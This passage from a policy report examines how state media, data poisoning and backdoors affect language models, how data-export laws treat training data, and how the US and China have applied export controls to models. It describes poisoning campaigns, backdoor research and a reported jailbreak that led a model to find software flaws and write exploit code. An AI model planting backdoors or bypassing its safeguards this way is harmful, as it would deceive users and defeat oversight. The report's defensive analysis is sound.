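State media can also change a model without anyone intending it. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared Chinese government-scripted and government-selected news with the Chinese part of a public training dataset. It found matching passages in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent of the total. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share with matches ranged from about 3 to 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so removing those sites would leave most of the matching documents in the dataset.

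The researchers then trained an open-weight model further on such news. After 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80 per cent of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Commercial models also gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 37 countries whose languages are spoken largely within their own borders, models tended to describe governments more favourably in the languages of countries with less media freedom.

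The comparison between countries cannot prove what caused the pattern, but the training experiment makes state media a plausible explanation. Waight and colleagues believe the influence so far has been indirect and unintentional, but they worry that governments may now pursue it deliberately. The effect of China's ordinary media control on models is better documented than the effect of Russia's suspected campaign to influence them.

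This makes it hard to attribute a biased answer to an attack. Investigators may be able to link a website to a government, but they must still show that its operators wanted to influence models and that a particular answer came from their text. Lawfare distinguishes the Pravda network, which it treats as a deliberate attempt to corrupt chatbots, from another Russian operation, Storm-1516, whose false stories chatbots picked up after they had spread widely online, but both can produce the same false answer. Alyukov and colleagues note that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, so boasts by the suspected operators are not reliable evidence either.

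A backdoor would be harder still to trace, because its author could have posted the poisoned data anonymously years earlier. Even deliberate conduct by a developer is hard to prove. For instance, the pattern CrowdStrike found in the code DeepSeek wrote for Tibetans and Uighurs could come from associations in the training text.

### What the allied agencies recommend

In May 2025 the NSA's AI Security Center published voluntary guidance with CISA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) is addressed mainly to organisations that use AI, including defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. Its central recommendations are ways to detect changes to data:

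- A provenance record shows where each piece of data came from and what happened to it. The agencies want a signed ledger to which people can add entries but whose old entries they cannot alter.
- A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file. If anyone changes the file, the code no longer matches.
- A digital signature identifies who approved a version of the data, so that an attacker can't simply replace both the file and its hash.

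These methods work well for datasets that consist of lists of web addresses. If a listed site's owner lets its address expire, someone else can buy it and post different material there. The agencies estimate that an attacker could control enough of some datasets to manipulate them this way for $60 to $1,000. If the list's compiler records a hash of each original file, later users can reject any file that has changed.

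A hash is much less useful for text that a developer collects directly from the web, because there is no trusted original to compare it with. A hash also cannot show that the original file was harmless. Similarly, Sherman (2025) notes in *Securing data in the AI supply chain* that encryption and access controls protect stored data but don't stop a developer from collecting poisoned data. Sherman recommends better filters, tests for backdoors and closer checks on suppliers. Some governments avoid part of the risk by banning certain foreign models from official use.

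For web text, the agencies suggest trusting information only if it appears on many different sites. This would stop an attacker with one website, but the Pravda network has well over a hundred. Developers would also need to check that the sites are independent of one another.

The agencies also suggest adding clean data to "outnumber" poisoned examples, provided that these are few. The study by Souly and colleagues, published five months later, casts doubt on this advice. It found that even a few poisoned examples can create a backdoor and that adding clean data alongside them made little difference, although later training on clean data did weaken a backdoor. The advice still makes sense against random errors and general loss of quality.

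IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research organisation, also funds research on detecting backdoors through its TrojAI programme. IAPS's *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) urges the government to extend the programme to defences against sabotage throughout a model's life. This would address a gap in the agencies' guidance, because an organisation that downloads a finished model often cannot inspect its training data.

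### China's warnings

China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence agency, warned of data poisoning as early as November 2023, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. In July 2025 the ministry warned that biased data could help "anti-China hostile forces abroad" stir up unrest, according to Global Times (2025). The ministry also accused unnamed Western countries of running large numbers of social media accounts for similar purposes.

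The ministry's best-known figure comes from an August 2025 article, in which it said that harmful outputs can increase by 11.2 per cent if just 0.01 per cent of the training text is false (Zou, 2025, *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says*). The ministry attributed this to research that Zou's report does not identify. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model gave harmful answers before. If the increase is relative and the model previously gave 100 harmful answers in 10,000, it would now give about 111. The ministry also warned of "recursive pollution", in which false text written by AI becomes training data for later models.

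Global Times' *China’s state security authorities warn of AI-enabled data poisoning risks* (2026) reports further warnings in April 2026. OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news coverage, describes a covert industry that plants false data and backdoors in Chinese models. It describes foreign interference as an added danger but names no foreign government.

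Chinese officials use "poisoning" more broadly than the allied agencies do. China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026) cites a November 2025 article in the journal *National Governance* that links AI poisoning with "ideological attack". In December the ministry warned about models "systematically biased toward Western perspectives". The allied agencies also want developers to remove false information, but they mostly recommend records and technical checks that work regardless of a text's political content. Under the Chinese usage, an accurate foreign news report could count as contamination if it contradicts the official view.

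This difference would complicate any agreement between the two sides on protecting training data. They could exchange hashes of altered files or warnings about known backdoors without agreeing on politics. A shared list of poisoned websites would be much harder to agree on, because Chinese officials might want to list Western news sites, while a European developer might want to list sites carrying the state-scripted articles that Beijing regards as reliable.

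## Laws that treat data as a security asset

Governments worry at least as much about their own data leaving the country as about poisoned data entering it. Data can matter to national security because they reveal things about people and places, or because a model can learn from them. Legislators wrote most current laws to keep revealing records away from foreign spies. Officials now expect some of these laws to keep training data away from foreign AI developers too, but the laws are less suited to that purpose.

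### What data reveal and what they can train

Ordinary commercial data can reveal military secrets. The Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) cites journalists who obtained 3.6 billion location points from a data broker and could work out from them where tens of thousands of national security and military officials lived and worked. WIRED bought similar data about phones in Germany and found signals from up to 189 devices inside Büchel Air Base, where the United States reportedly keeps nuclear weapons. The data showed the main entrances and where staff went when they left the base.

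A spy may need only one person's records to blackmail an official, but the value of a training set depends on its size, accuracy and variety, because a model learns from patterns across many examples. Sherman recalls that around 2018 many people in Washington called data "the new oil" and expected the country with the most data to lead in AI. Some analysts objected even then that quality and diversity also mattered.

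The main American law on data exports applies only to data about people and certain government sites, so it does not cover some very useful training data. A collection of programming problems with expert solutions, for example, could make a model much better at writing code but contains nothing personal that could be used for blackmail. Dagher (2026) argues in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* that American companies are selling purpose-built training data to Chinese laboratories and that officials could use other existing laws to stop them.

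### China's three classes of data

The National People's Congress' *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) took effect on 1 September 2021. It ranks data by their importance to the economy and society, and by the harm that would follow if someone altered, destroyed, leaked or misused them, so it covers sabotage as well as theft.

| Class | What it includes | Main consequence |
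|---|---|---|
| Core data | Data related to national security, the lifelines of the economy, important matters of people's livelihood and major public interests | The strictest management |
| Important data | Data that regulators identify as sensitive for their region or industry | Risk assessments for the regulator, and official approval before export |
| General data | Everything else | Ordinary security duties, with separate export rules for personal data |

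Article 21's definition of core data, quoted by the Chinese law firm Han Kun (2021), is broad enough to cover almost anything the government considers vital. Important data caused companies more trouble in practice because the law left local governments and industry regulators to define it (Clifford Chance, *PRC Data Security Law*, 2021). A company could not tell from the law alone whether it held any.

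The law also lets the government review any data activity that may threaten national security and impose export controls on data related to national security, according to the American law firm Morgan Lewis (2021). It bars anyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign court or police force without official approval, according to the translation published by China Justice Observer. This ban covers any amount of data in all three classes.

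China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, later set the detailed export rules. From September 2022 a company needed a government security assessment to export important data, or personal data above certain volumes. In March 2024 the regulator relaxed the rules by raising the threshold for ordinary personal data from 100,000 people to 1 million. It also told companies that they need not treat data as important unless officials had notified them or published a list. The threshold for sensitive personal data, which includes medical records, stayed at 10,000 people, so the changes helped online shops much more than hospitals.

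China also wants companies to use and trade more data. In 2020 its leaders listed data as a factor of production, alongside land, labour, capital and technology. A December 2022 policy separated the rights to hold data, process it and sell products made from it, so that several companies could profit from one dataset. Since January 2024 companies have been able to record some data as assets in their accounts.

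These two policies can support each other. A company can trade data more confidently at home if it knows which class the data belongs to, and export limits leave more of the benefit to Chinese developers. China has also proposed technology export controls that would cover training data. But the policies work together only if regulators publish clear lists, because a company that is unsure of a dataset's class may not share it even with another Chinese company.

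### The US Data Security Program

The United States has no general law on data exports. Its main instrument is the Data Security Program, which the Department of Justice created under an executive order of February 2024. The program took effect on 8 April 2025, and duties to check business partners and carry out audits followed on 6 October, according to the department's FAQ, *Data Security Program* (2025). The rules were still in place on 15 July 2026, according to the eCFR's *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data*. The Department of Justice's *Data Security* describes them as "effectively export controls" and lists AI development among the uses of data that concern the department.

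The program identifies six countries of concern: China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. It also applies to companies based in these countries, foreigners who live there or work for their governments or companies, and foreign companies at least half owned by these countries or by others the program covers. Because residence matters more than nationality, a Chinese citizen living in the United States normally counts as an American under the program. By contrast, the directive that suspended access to two Anthropic models in June 2026 applied to all foreign nationals.

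The rules apply once the data cover enough people or devices to count as "bulk".

| Type of data about Americans | Bulk if it covers |
|---|---|
| Human genetic sequences | More than 100 people |
| Other large-scale biological data, such as protein measurements | More than 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face scans and voice prints | More than 1,000 people |
| Location to within 1,000 metres | More than 1,000 devices |
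| Health data | More than 10,000 people |
| Financial data | More than 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a passport number | More than 100,000 people |

If a dataset combines several types of data, the lowest applicable threshold counts. Locations within mapped areas around sensitive government sites have no threshold, and neither does personal data that a seller advertises as concerning government staff.

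An American company may not sell or license bulk data to a country of concern or to anyone the program covers there. It may hire suppliers or employees from that group, or accept investment from it, if it meets security requirements set by the cybersecurity agency CISA, such as collecting less data and masking or encrypting what the other party could see. But the program bans all of these deals when they involve bulk genetic or similar biological data.

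The program regulates commerce, which leaves gaps. In an example from the Department of Justice, an American scientist sends bulk genetic data to a co-author in a country of concern. The program does not apply because no money or other benefit changes hands. A hospital may also share genetic data with a Chinese laboratory for research funded by a US government grant, subject to the grant's conditions.

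A seller could try to stay below the thresholds by splitting data among several buyers. The program adds up transfers between the same two parties over 12 months, so a company that divided 50,000 health records equally among six unrelated Chinese buyers would send each about 8,333, which is below the limit. Splitting the records to avoid the rules would be illegal, but officials would have to show that this was the purpose.

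### Anonymised data and AI training

The thresholds apply even if a company has removed or encrypted the names in the data. The Department of Justice reasons that a foreign government could still identify people by combining large datasets. For example, if a phone spends every night at one address and every day at an airbase, those locations can soon reveal its owner. A company can still use good masking to meet the security requirements for hiring a supplier.

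Several examples in the rule deal with AI. In one, the American subsidiary of a company from a country of concern trains a chatbot on bulk health data and sells access to it worldwide, including to its parent. The chatbot can reproduce patients' data if prompted in certain ways. The Department of Justice treats the sale of access as a prohibited sale of the data itself, because the subsidiary knew or should have known what the chatbot could reveal.

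In another example, an American company that runs self-driving cars sells their location data to its parent company in China or another country of concern, to help the parent develop AI. The program prohibits this sale too, but because the data show where people drive, not because they can train a model. The program might not cover a sale of only road footage without locations or identifiable people, although that footage could be more useful for training.

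The thresholds are also a poor measure of training value. If a health record contains 2,000 tokens, 10,000 records contain 20 million. That is about 0.00014 per cent of the text DeepSeek used to pretrain V3, far too little to affect a general model's knowledge, though the records could still be valuable for a specialised medical model. The thresholds make more sense as a measure of how many people a foreign intelligence service could learn about.

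A separate law, the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act of 2024, covers more of the material that models learn from, including photographs, videos and private messages. It applies only to data brokers, which trade in other people's data. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces it, has warned some brokers that they were offering information on who belonged to the armed forces, according to JD Supra's *Data Brokers and Their Partners Navigate New Compliance Regimes*. Private plaintiffs have begun to cite the Justice Department's rule in lawsuits under wiretapping laws.

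### Rights and foreign governments in the European Union

European Union data law is based on the rights of individuals. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, allows personal data to leave the Union only if they remain adequately protected. The European Commission can decide that a country's laws protect personal data well enough. For other countries, a company usually signs standard contract terms with the recipient. National security is mainly the responsibility of the member states, which is one reason EU data law has no list of adversary countries like the American one.

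The GDPR limits what foreign intelligence services can obtain. In 2020 the EU's highest court struck down an agreement on data transfers to the United States because American surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection. It also told companies that transfer data under contracts to check whether the destination country's government could override those contracts. In May 2025 Ireland's data protection authority fined TikTok €530 million, mainly because the company had not shown that Europeans' data was adequately protected when staff in China accessed it remotely. TikTok has challenged the decision.

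The GDPR does not cover truly anonymous data. The EU's Data Act, most of which has applied since 12 September 2025, fills part of this gap. It requires cloud companies to take steps to prevent foreign governments from accessing non-personal data held in the EU when that access would conflict with EU law or a member state's law. It does not stop the data's owner from sending them abroad, so a factory can still sell its machine records to a foreign AI developer.

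### Russia's storage rule

A data localisation law requires companies to store certain data inside the country. Since September 2015 Russia has required companies that collect its citizens' personal data to keep it in databases on Russian territory, and in 2016 it blocked the professional network LinkedIn for failing to comply. Companies may send copies abroad, but since March 2023 they have had to notify the regulator first, and the regulator can forbid the transfer.

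A rule that data must be stored in Russia does little to hide it from foreign spies if a second copy is legally kept abroad. The rule does guarantee that the Russian authorities can reach the Russian copy under their own law, which may make people less safe if they fear their own government more than a foreign one.

### Sending 50,000 health records abroad

Suppose a hospital company wants a foreign developer to train a diagnostic model on the records of 50,000 patients, with no genetic data included. Ordinary medical privacy law also applies, but the security rules alone lead to very different results.

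An American company with five times as many records as the bulk threshold may not sell or license them to a Chinese developer, even with the names removed. It could hire the developer to train the model if it met CISA's security requirements, although these might leave the developer with too little usable information. It could not hire the developer for this work if the records included genetic sequences for more than 100 patients. The company could sell the records to a German developer if the contract banned resale to countries of concern, but it would have to report any known or suspected breach of that ban within 14 days.

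A European company that wants to send health data to China needs a legal ground for using the data, such as explicit consent, and another for the transfer. The Commission has not approved China's laws as adequate, so the company would probably rely on a contract and an assessment of whether Chinese authorities could override it. The TikTok decision suggests that relying on these is difficult. The GDPR no longer applies if the company makes the records truly anonymous, but this is hard with detailed medical histories, because a rare illness, an age and a town may together identify a patient.

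A Chinese company that sends sensitive data on more than 10,000 patients abroad needs a government security assessment and normally each patient's separate consent. A Russian company must keep the original database in Russia and notify the regulator before it sends a copy abroad.

The company could instead train the model at home and send only the finished weights.

| Origin of the records | If the records leave | If only the weights leave |
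|---|---|---|
| United States, to China | Sale banned; training by a hired developer allowed under security requirements | Probably outside the program unless the model can reproduce patients' data |
| United States, to Germany | Sale allowed with a ban on resale to countries of concern | The same test applies, with the same ban on resale if the model fails it |
| European Union, to China | Legal ground, contract and assessment of Chinese law | Outside the GDPR only if people are very unlikely to extract patients' data |
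| China, to any country | Government security assessment | Depends on whether the weights reveal patients' data or count as important data |
| Russia, to any country | Original stays in Russia; notice to the regulator | The storage rule has little direct effect, because the database stays in place |

The American entries about weights are an interpretation based on the chatbot example and the Justice Department's statement that the program does not cover inferences on their own. The European Union's board of national data protection authorities said in December 2024 that regulators must judge case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. China's law defines data as any record of information, which is broad enough to include weights.

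Much therefore depends on whether the model has memorised its training data. The company can test this by giving the model the first half of a real record and checking whether it completes the rest. The company can also add invented records to the training data and check whether the trained model repeats them. A recipient who holds the weights can make unlimited attempts to extract data, so a model that passes these tests through an API may not be safe to hand over as a file.

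If the model passes, the foreign developer gets most of the training value of the records without receiving them. This is a great improvement for patients, but the law has almost completely failed a government that wants to deny a rival the benefit of its data. A rule meant to keep training value from a rival would have to control the model, even if nobody could learn anything about a patient from it.

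### A framework for protecting the data themselves

Export laws restrict who may receive data, but they do not by themselves protect it from theft. Sherman, writing for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, offers a framework for choosing protections. It divides the data in AI systems into seven components: training data, testing data, models, their architectures, their weights, and the APIs and software development kits that carry data to and from a model. An organisation can assess the risks to each component in three ways.

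- The state of the data: Stored records need encryption and strict limits on who can open them. Records on their way to another computer need protection against interception, and records in use need closer monitoring because software often has to decrypt them.
- The threat actor: The organisation asks who wants the data and what that attacker can do. A criminal may want patients' details to sell, while a foreign agency may look for the records of a few officials.
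- The supplier: The organisation checks who collected the data, who else could change them, and whether a foreign government could put pressure on any of those involved. Sherman compares this with the checks that banks make on their customers.

All three matter to the hospital company at different times. It can encrypt its archive perfectly and still lose the records if a contractor downloads them to an infected laptop during training.

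Sherman finds that existing security practice covers many of the risks, so organisations do not need to invent new protections just because the data are for AI. The main exceptions are poisoning and backdoors. Sherman reached this conclusion by matching risks with published security standards, and did not measure how well organisations apply them. The framework also leaves out AI agents, although an agent with permission to open every patient record can leak them without breaking any access rule.

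The framework also helps explain the differences between the laws. The American program focuses on the threat actor. It lists countries and the people connected with them, and requires protections for the data only in deals it restricts. China starts with the data and assesses how much harm their loss would do. The GDPR focuses on the legal system of the place where the data will go. A company that satisfies one government has therefore often not addressed what another requires.

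### What it costs to keep data at home

Localisation has some security benefits. Domestic police can inspect a local data centre, and a foreign government cannot order it to shut down if local companies own and run it. But a server's location does not determine who controls it. A 2018 US law lets courts order American cloud companies to hand over data they store abroad. A European hospital that moves its records from Virginia to an American company's data centre in Frankfurt is still exposed to such orders.

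Keeping data inside a country does not stop insiders from selling it. According to the Department of Justice, researchers in November 2024 described black-market services that pay employees of Chinese technology and telecommunications companies for access to personal data. Customers could buy call records, bank details, flight records and phone locations. Export controls on this data would not have affected these sales, although buyers could pass the information to a foreign intelligence service.

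Requiring data to be stored inside a country can make it less safe in a war. Ukraine required its government to keep certain data on domestic servers until parliament changed the law a week before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Agencies then copied important records to foreign data centres that Russian missiles could not easily reach.

The cost for AI is greatest where each country has few examples. Suppose a disease affects one person in 10,000. A country of 5 million people has about 500 patients, while ten such countries together have 5,000. The random error in a simple estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of patients, so a researcher limited to one country faces an error about 3.2 times as large:

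√(5,000 / 500) ≈ 3.2

Hospitals can avoid part of this loss by training a shared model at each site in turn and moving only the weights, but they must accept the risk that the weights contain memorised records. Companies must also pay for separate data centres and staff in each country. A large cloud company can spread that expense over many customers, which gives it an advantage over the smaller domestic companies that localisation laws often aim to help.

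Restrictions aimed at particular recipients are less burdensome. Under the Data Security Program, an American hospital can work with developers in most of the world, and a research group in Germany does not have to build a data centre in the United States. But officials must keep track of owners, employees and resellers, and one dishonest intermediary can defeat the rule. That effort is easy to justify for genetic data or the movements of military staff, where a leak may do harm for decades. It is harder to justify for ordinary records whose main value to a rival is as training material, because the rival can often find a substitute.

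## Export controls on models

Data laws often do not cover finished models. The United States and China have both tried to restrict models directly through export controls, which governments originally developed for goods such as weapons and machine tools.

### How an export control works

The government publishes a list that describes each controlled item, usually by technical properties such as a chip's speed. An exporter whose product matches a description has to consider the destination, the recipient and the intended use. These determine whether the exporter can ship without permission, needs a licence, or cannot export the item at all. A licence often carries conditions, such as a ban on the buyer passing the item on to a third country.

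Export controls work fairly well for chips because each chip can be in only one place, so importing 10,000 chips gives a country only 10,000 to use. To export a chip, the seller has to give it up and a carrier has to take it across a border, where customs officers can open the box.

Exporting a model's weights means copying them, so the developer keeps the original. No customs officer sees the download, and the recipient can make further copies for almost nothing, so one licensed export to one company could supply a whole country.

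A foreigner can also use a model without receiving its weights. When a customer in Berlin sends a question to a model in Virginia, the customer receives text and the weights stay in Virginia. A law that counts only transfers of weights as exports would therefore let people anywhere use even the most dangerous model remotely. Extending the law to cover use might require permission for every foreign customer, and developers would have to find out which customers are foreign.

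Governments faced part of this problem long before AI, because they also control software and technical drawings, which people can copy. But unlike a drawing, a model can be very useful to someone who has no access to the file.

### The American rule of January 2025

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the "AI diffusion" rule, which applied export controls to advanced chips and to the weights of some advanced models. According to an AI-generated summary from Caixin Global (2025), a Chinese business publication, the rule covered weights that developers anywhere in the world had produced with American chips. It exempted advanced open models because officials thought their economic and social benefits outweighed the threat.

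The exemption spared officials from licensing files that anyone could download. It also let a developer avoid the control by publishing a model's weights, which would spread them further than any licensed sale.

The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule because it "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The department next acted against models in June 2026, targeting two that no export restriction had covered before.

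### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. On 12 June, the US government ordered the company to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign staff. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter cited national security authorities but gave no details of the concern.

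The reasons came out indirectly. According to 9to5Mac, an administration official told Axios that another company had claimed it could jailbreak Mythos, which means getting around the model's safeguards, usually with carefully worded prompts. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) instead describes a jailbreak of Fable 5 by researchers at Amazon. They prompted the model to identify several software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. A weakness in Fable 5 would be more serious for the public than one in Mythos, because many more people could use Fable 5.

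Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration code. If these results are right, any ability the order denied foreign attackers was available from other models, one of them a Chinese model that Washington cannot switch off. Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in this finding, and the government has not published evidence against it.

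The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access to the models even for Americans whom the order did not restrict. Its other models stayed available.

The restrictions ended in two stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). Its spokesman, Benno Kass, said the department had worked to keep America ahead in AI "while safeguarding our security", but did not explain the danger. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. The first stage was easier to administer than the original order because a company can check whether its customer is a particular American security firm, but can rarely tell the nationality of the person typing.

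Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic says it stops the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. In a post about the decision, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. In his letter lifting the controls, the German broadcaster DW reported, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had promised in return to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

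### Stretching the law from transfer to use

The Commerce Department did not publish the order or its legal basis. According to Just Security, the basis was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department privately inform a company that it needs a licence for activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials have used such "is-informed" letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. Axios reported that the June order required a licence "for the export, re-export or domestic transfer" of the models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known use of American export control powers of this kind.

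The department took the new step of treating the mere use of a model as an export. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) explains that Lutnick did this by applying laws about transfers of sensitive technology. A customer who asks Fable 5 to repair a program receives the repaired program, but no weights, source code or training methods.

There is a practical case for the order. A model's answers alone can help an attacker, so a rule that protects only the file would not address the danger that worried officials. Commerce also had few other ways to act quickly. The administration had already tried and failed to stop Anthropic from releasing the model, according to Axios, and Just Security notes that without broader safety rules the department may have only private letters to use.

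But export law was a poor fit for the problem. If Fable 5's safeguards were too weak, an American criminal could exploit them as easily as a foreign one, and the order left Americans free to use the model. The order also gave other developers no standard to follow. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process that was transparent and based on technical facts. It warned that no developer could release a new model if one narrow jailbreak were enough to have it withdrawn, since probably no model can resist every attempt.

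After the dispute, Anthropic and several partners began drafting a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. They propose to score how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can discover it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure. A published scale would let outsiders judge whether an order was proportionate. Without one, nobody could settle the speculation that officials had singled out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply-chain risk in February.

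### China's consultations and draft catalogue

Chinese officials began closed-door talks about foreign access to the country's best models in June 2026, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. In July they were still undecided, with options ranging from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The Ministry of Commerce asked companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting transfers of important training data abroad and foreign downloads of their model weights, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. Under those limits, foreign customers could still have used the models as a service. Both accounts rest on reports of private meetings.

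The proposal that followed on 16 October was milder towards open models. China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. A company may not export a prohibited technology, but it can apply for a licence to export a restricted one. The catalogue is much older than this dispute, and its previous revision, in July 2025, added technologies for making lithium-ion batteries (CSET, *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*).

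The table gives examples of the AI entries. Its details come mainly from Rong (2026), *No Escape: China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World*, an article in the Chinese magazine South Reviews.

| Field | Proposed ban | Proposed licence requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Models trained on China's core data and then offered as a service | Models trained on important data, and models that meet a test of compute, size or ranking |
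| AI agents | High-performance agents made mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Agents that reach set performance figures |
| Cyber tools | AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code | AI-assisted discovery of software flaws |
| Chips and clusters | None | Design of AI processors; fast links between chips in large clusters |

The entries based on core and important data would make it harder for companies to get round China's data law by exporting a model instead of the dataset. *What Is the "China AI Ban" About?* (2026), by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, explains that under the draft, whether a model is controlled depends on the origin of its data, whatever the model's size. Nobody has to show that the model memorised any records. But companies already found "important data" hard to identify, and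 a developer that buys text from many suppliers may not know whether any of it qualifies.

The agent entries are precise but may be hard to apply. One covers technology that lets an agent plan a chain of at least 20 subtasks, divide the work with 80 per cent accuracy and complete 90 per cent of the subtasks. Another covers systems in which at least 60 agents work together, and a third covers agents that can use at least 200 outside tools. An agent's success rate depends heavily on the tasks. The same agent might complete 95 per cent of the subtasks in booking a trip but 50 per cent of those in repairing a large program, so a company needs to know which tasks officials will use to test its agent.

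Comments closed on 15 November, and no final catalogue appears to have followed by early December. The thresholds are therefore still proposals.

### The three tests for a large model

A large model needs a licence under the draft if it meets any one of three tests:

- Its developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters (for this purpose, another word for weights).
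- It ranks among the top ten in the world in certain assessments.

A developer can estimate training compute from two numbers. For each token of training text, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (one multiplication and one addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. If *N* is the number of parameters in use and *D* the number of tokens, training takes roughly this many operations:

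*C* = 6*ND*

Many large models send each token through only a few of their specialised parts, and in that case *N* counts only the active parameters. A model with 2 trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active per token, trained on 30 trillion tokens, uses:

6 × (5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 operations

That is 9 per cent of the compute threshold. The developer would have to train the model on more than 330 trillion tokens to reach it. The model still needs a licence because of its size. The table compares it with three other hypothetical models.

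| Total parameters | Active per token | Training tokens | Operations | Meets the compute test? | Meets the size test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion | 50 billion | 30 trillion | 9 × 10^24 | No | Yes |
| 1.6 trillion | 50 billion | 30 trillion | 9 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 2 trillion | 2 trillion | 30 trillion | 3.6 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| 200 billion | 200 billion | 100 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | No |

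The first two models take the same computing power to train and might perform almost equally well, but only the first needs a licence because of its size. A developer could therefore avoid the size test by designing a slightly smaller model. The formula also leaves out computing used for failed experiments, reinforcement learning and any teacher model that supplied training examples.

A fixed compute threshold also becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If this continues at the 2012 to 2023 pace, after about 27 months a developer will be able to match a model trained with 10^26 operations using a tenth of the computing power, and the new model would fall below the threshold.

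A ranking keeps up with progress, but it creates different problems. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the draft does not name the assessments, which may concern performance, use or efficiency. A cheap and popular model could rank highly for use without being especially capable. A model could also need a licence in October but not in January because three foreign companies had released better models in between, which its developer could not have predicted when it signed a contract.

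Rong names three Chinese models above 2 trillion parameters: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. The draft would not restrict the versions of the first two that are already public. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so the control would apply to it in full. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is too small to meet the size test. Rong thinks it would meet the ranking test, but DeepSeek has published its weights too. At present, then, the draft would mainly restrict closed and unreleased models.

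None of the three tests measures the harm a model could do. The cyber entries come closer because they describe a dangerous skill directly, and they reflect the same concern as the American order of June.

### The registration duty already in force

Since 16 October, companies have had to register with the Ministry of Commerce before exporting any of the listed technologies. This requirement lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect, and it also covers exports that had begun but were not complete on 16 October. Companies have to report who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and at what expected price.

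The ministry lists three events that require registration, and it can add others by notice:

- A company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, for example by selling a patent.
- A company licenses Chinese technology for use abroad.
- A foreign party becomes the owner or actual controller of whoever holds the technology in China.

The third covers cases in which no file leaves the country. Rong connects the new policy with Manus, an AI agent start-up. Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and Meta announced that December that it was buying the company. China's planning commission prohibited the deal in April 2026, and in August Manus said it would remain independent. Under the new duty, the authorities would expect notice before a foreign takeover of technology held in China.

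Registration is lighter than licensing because the company only has to provide information and doesn't have to persuade the authorities. But exporters must judge for themselves whether they have to register, when they can't yet know whether a model counts as one of the top ten. Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax registered without difficulty and then published models and licensed them abroad. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that foreigners could already use DeepSeek's models, so this did not open a new market. But it showed that the authorities were willing to let open releases continue.

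### What each state counts as an export

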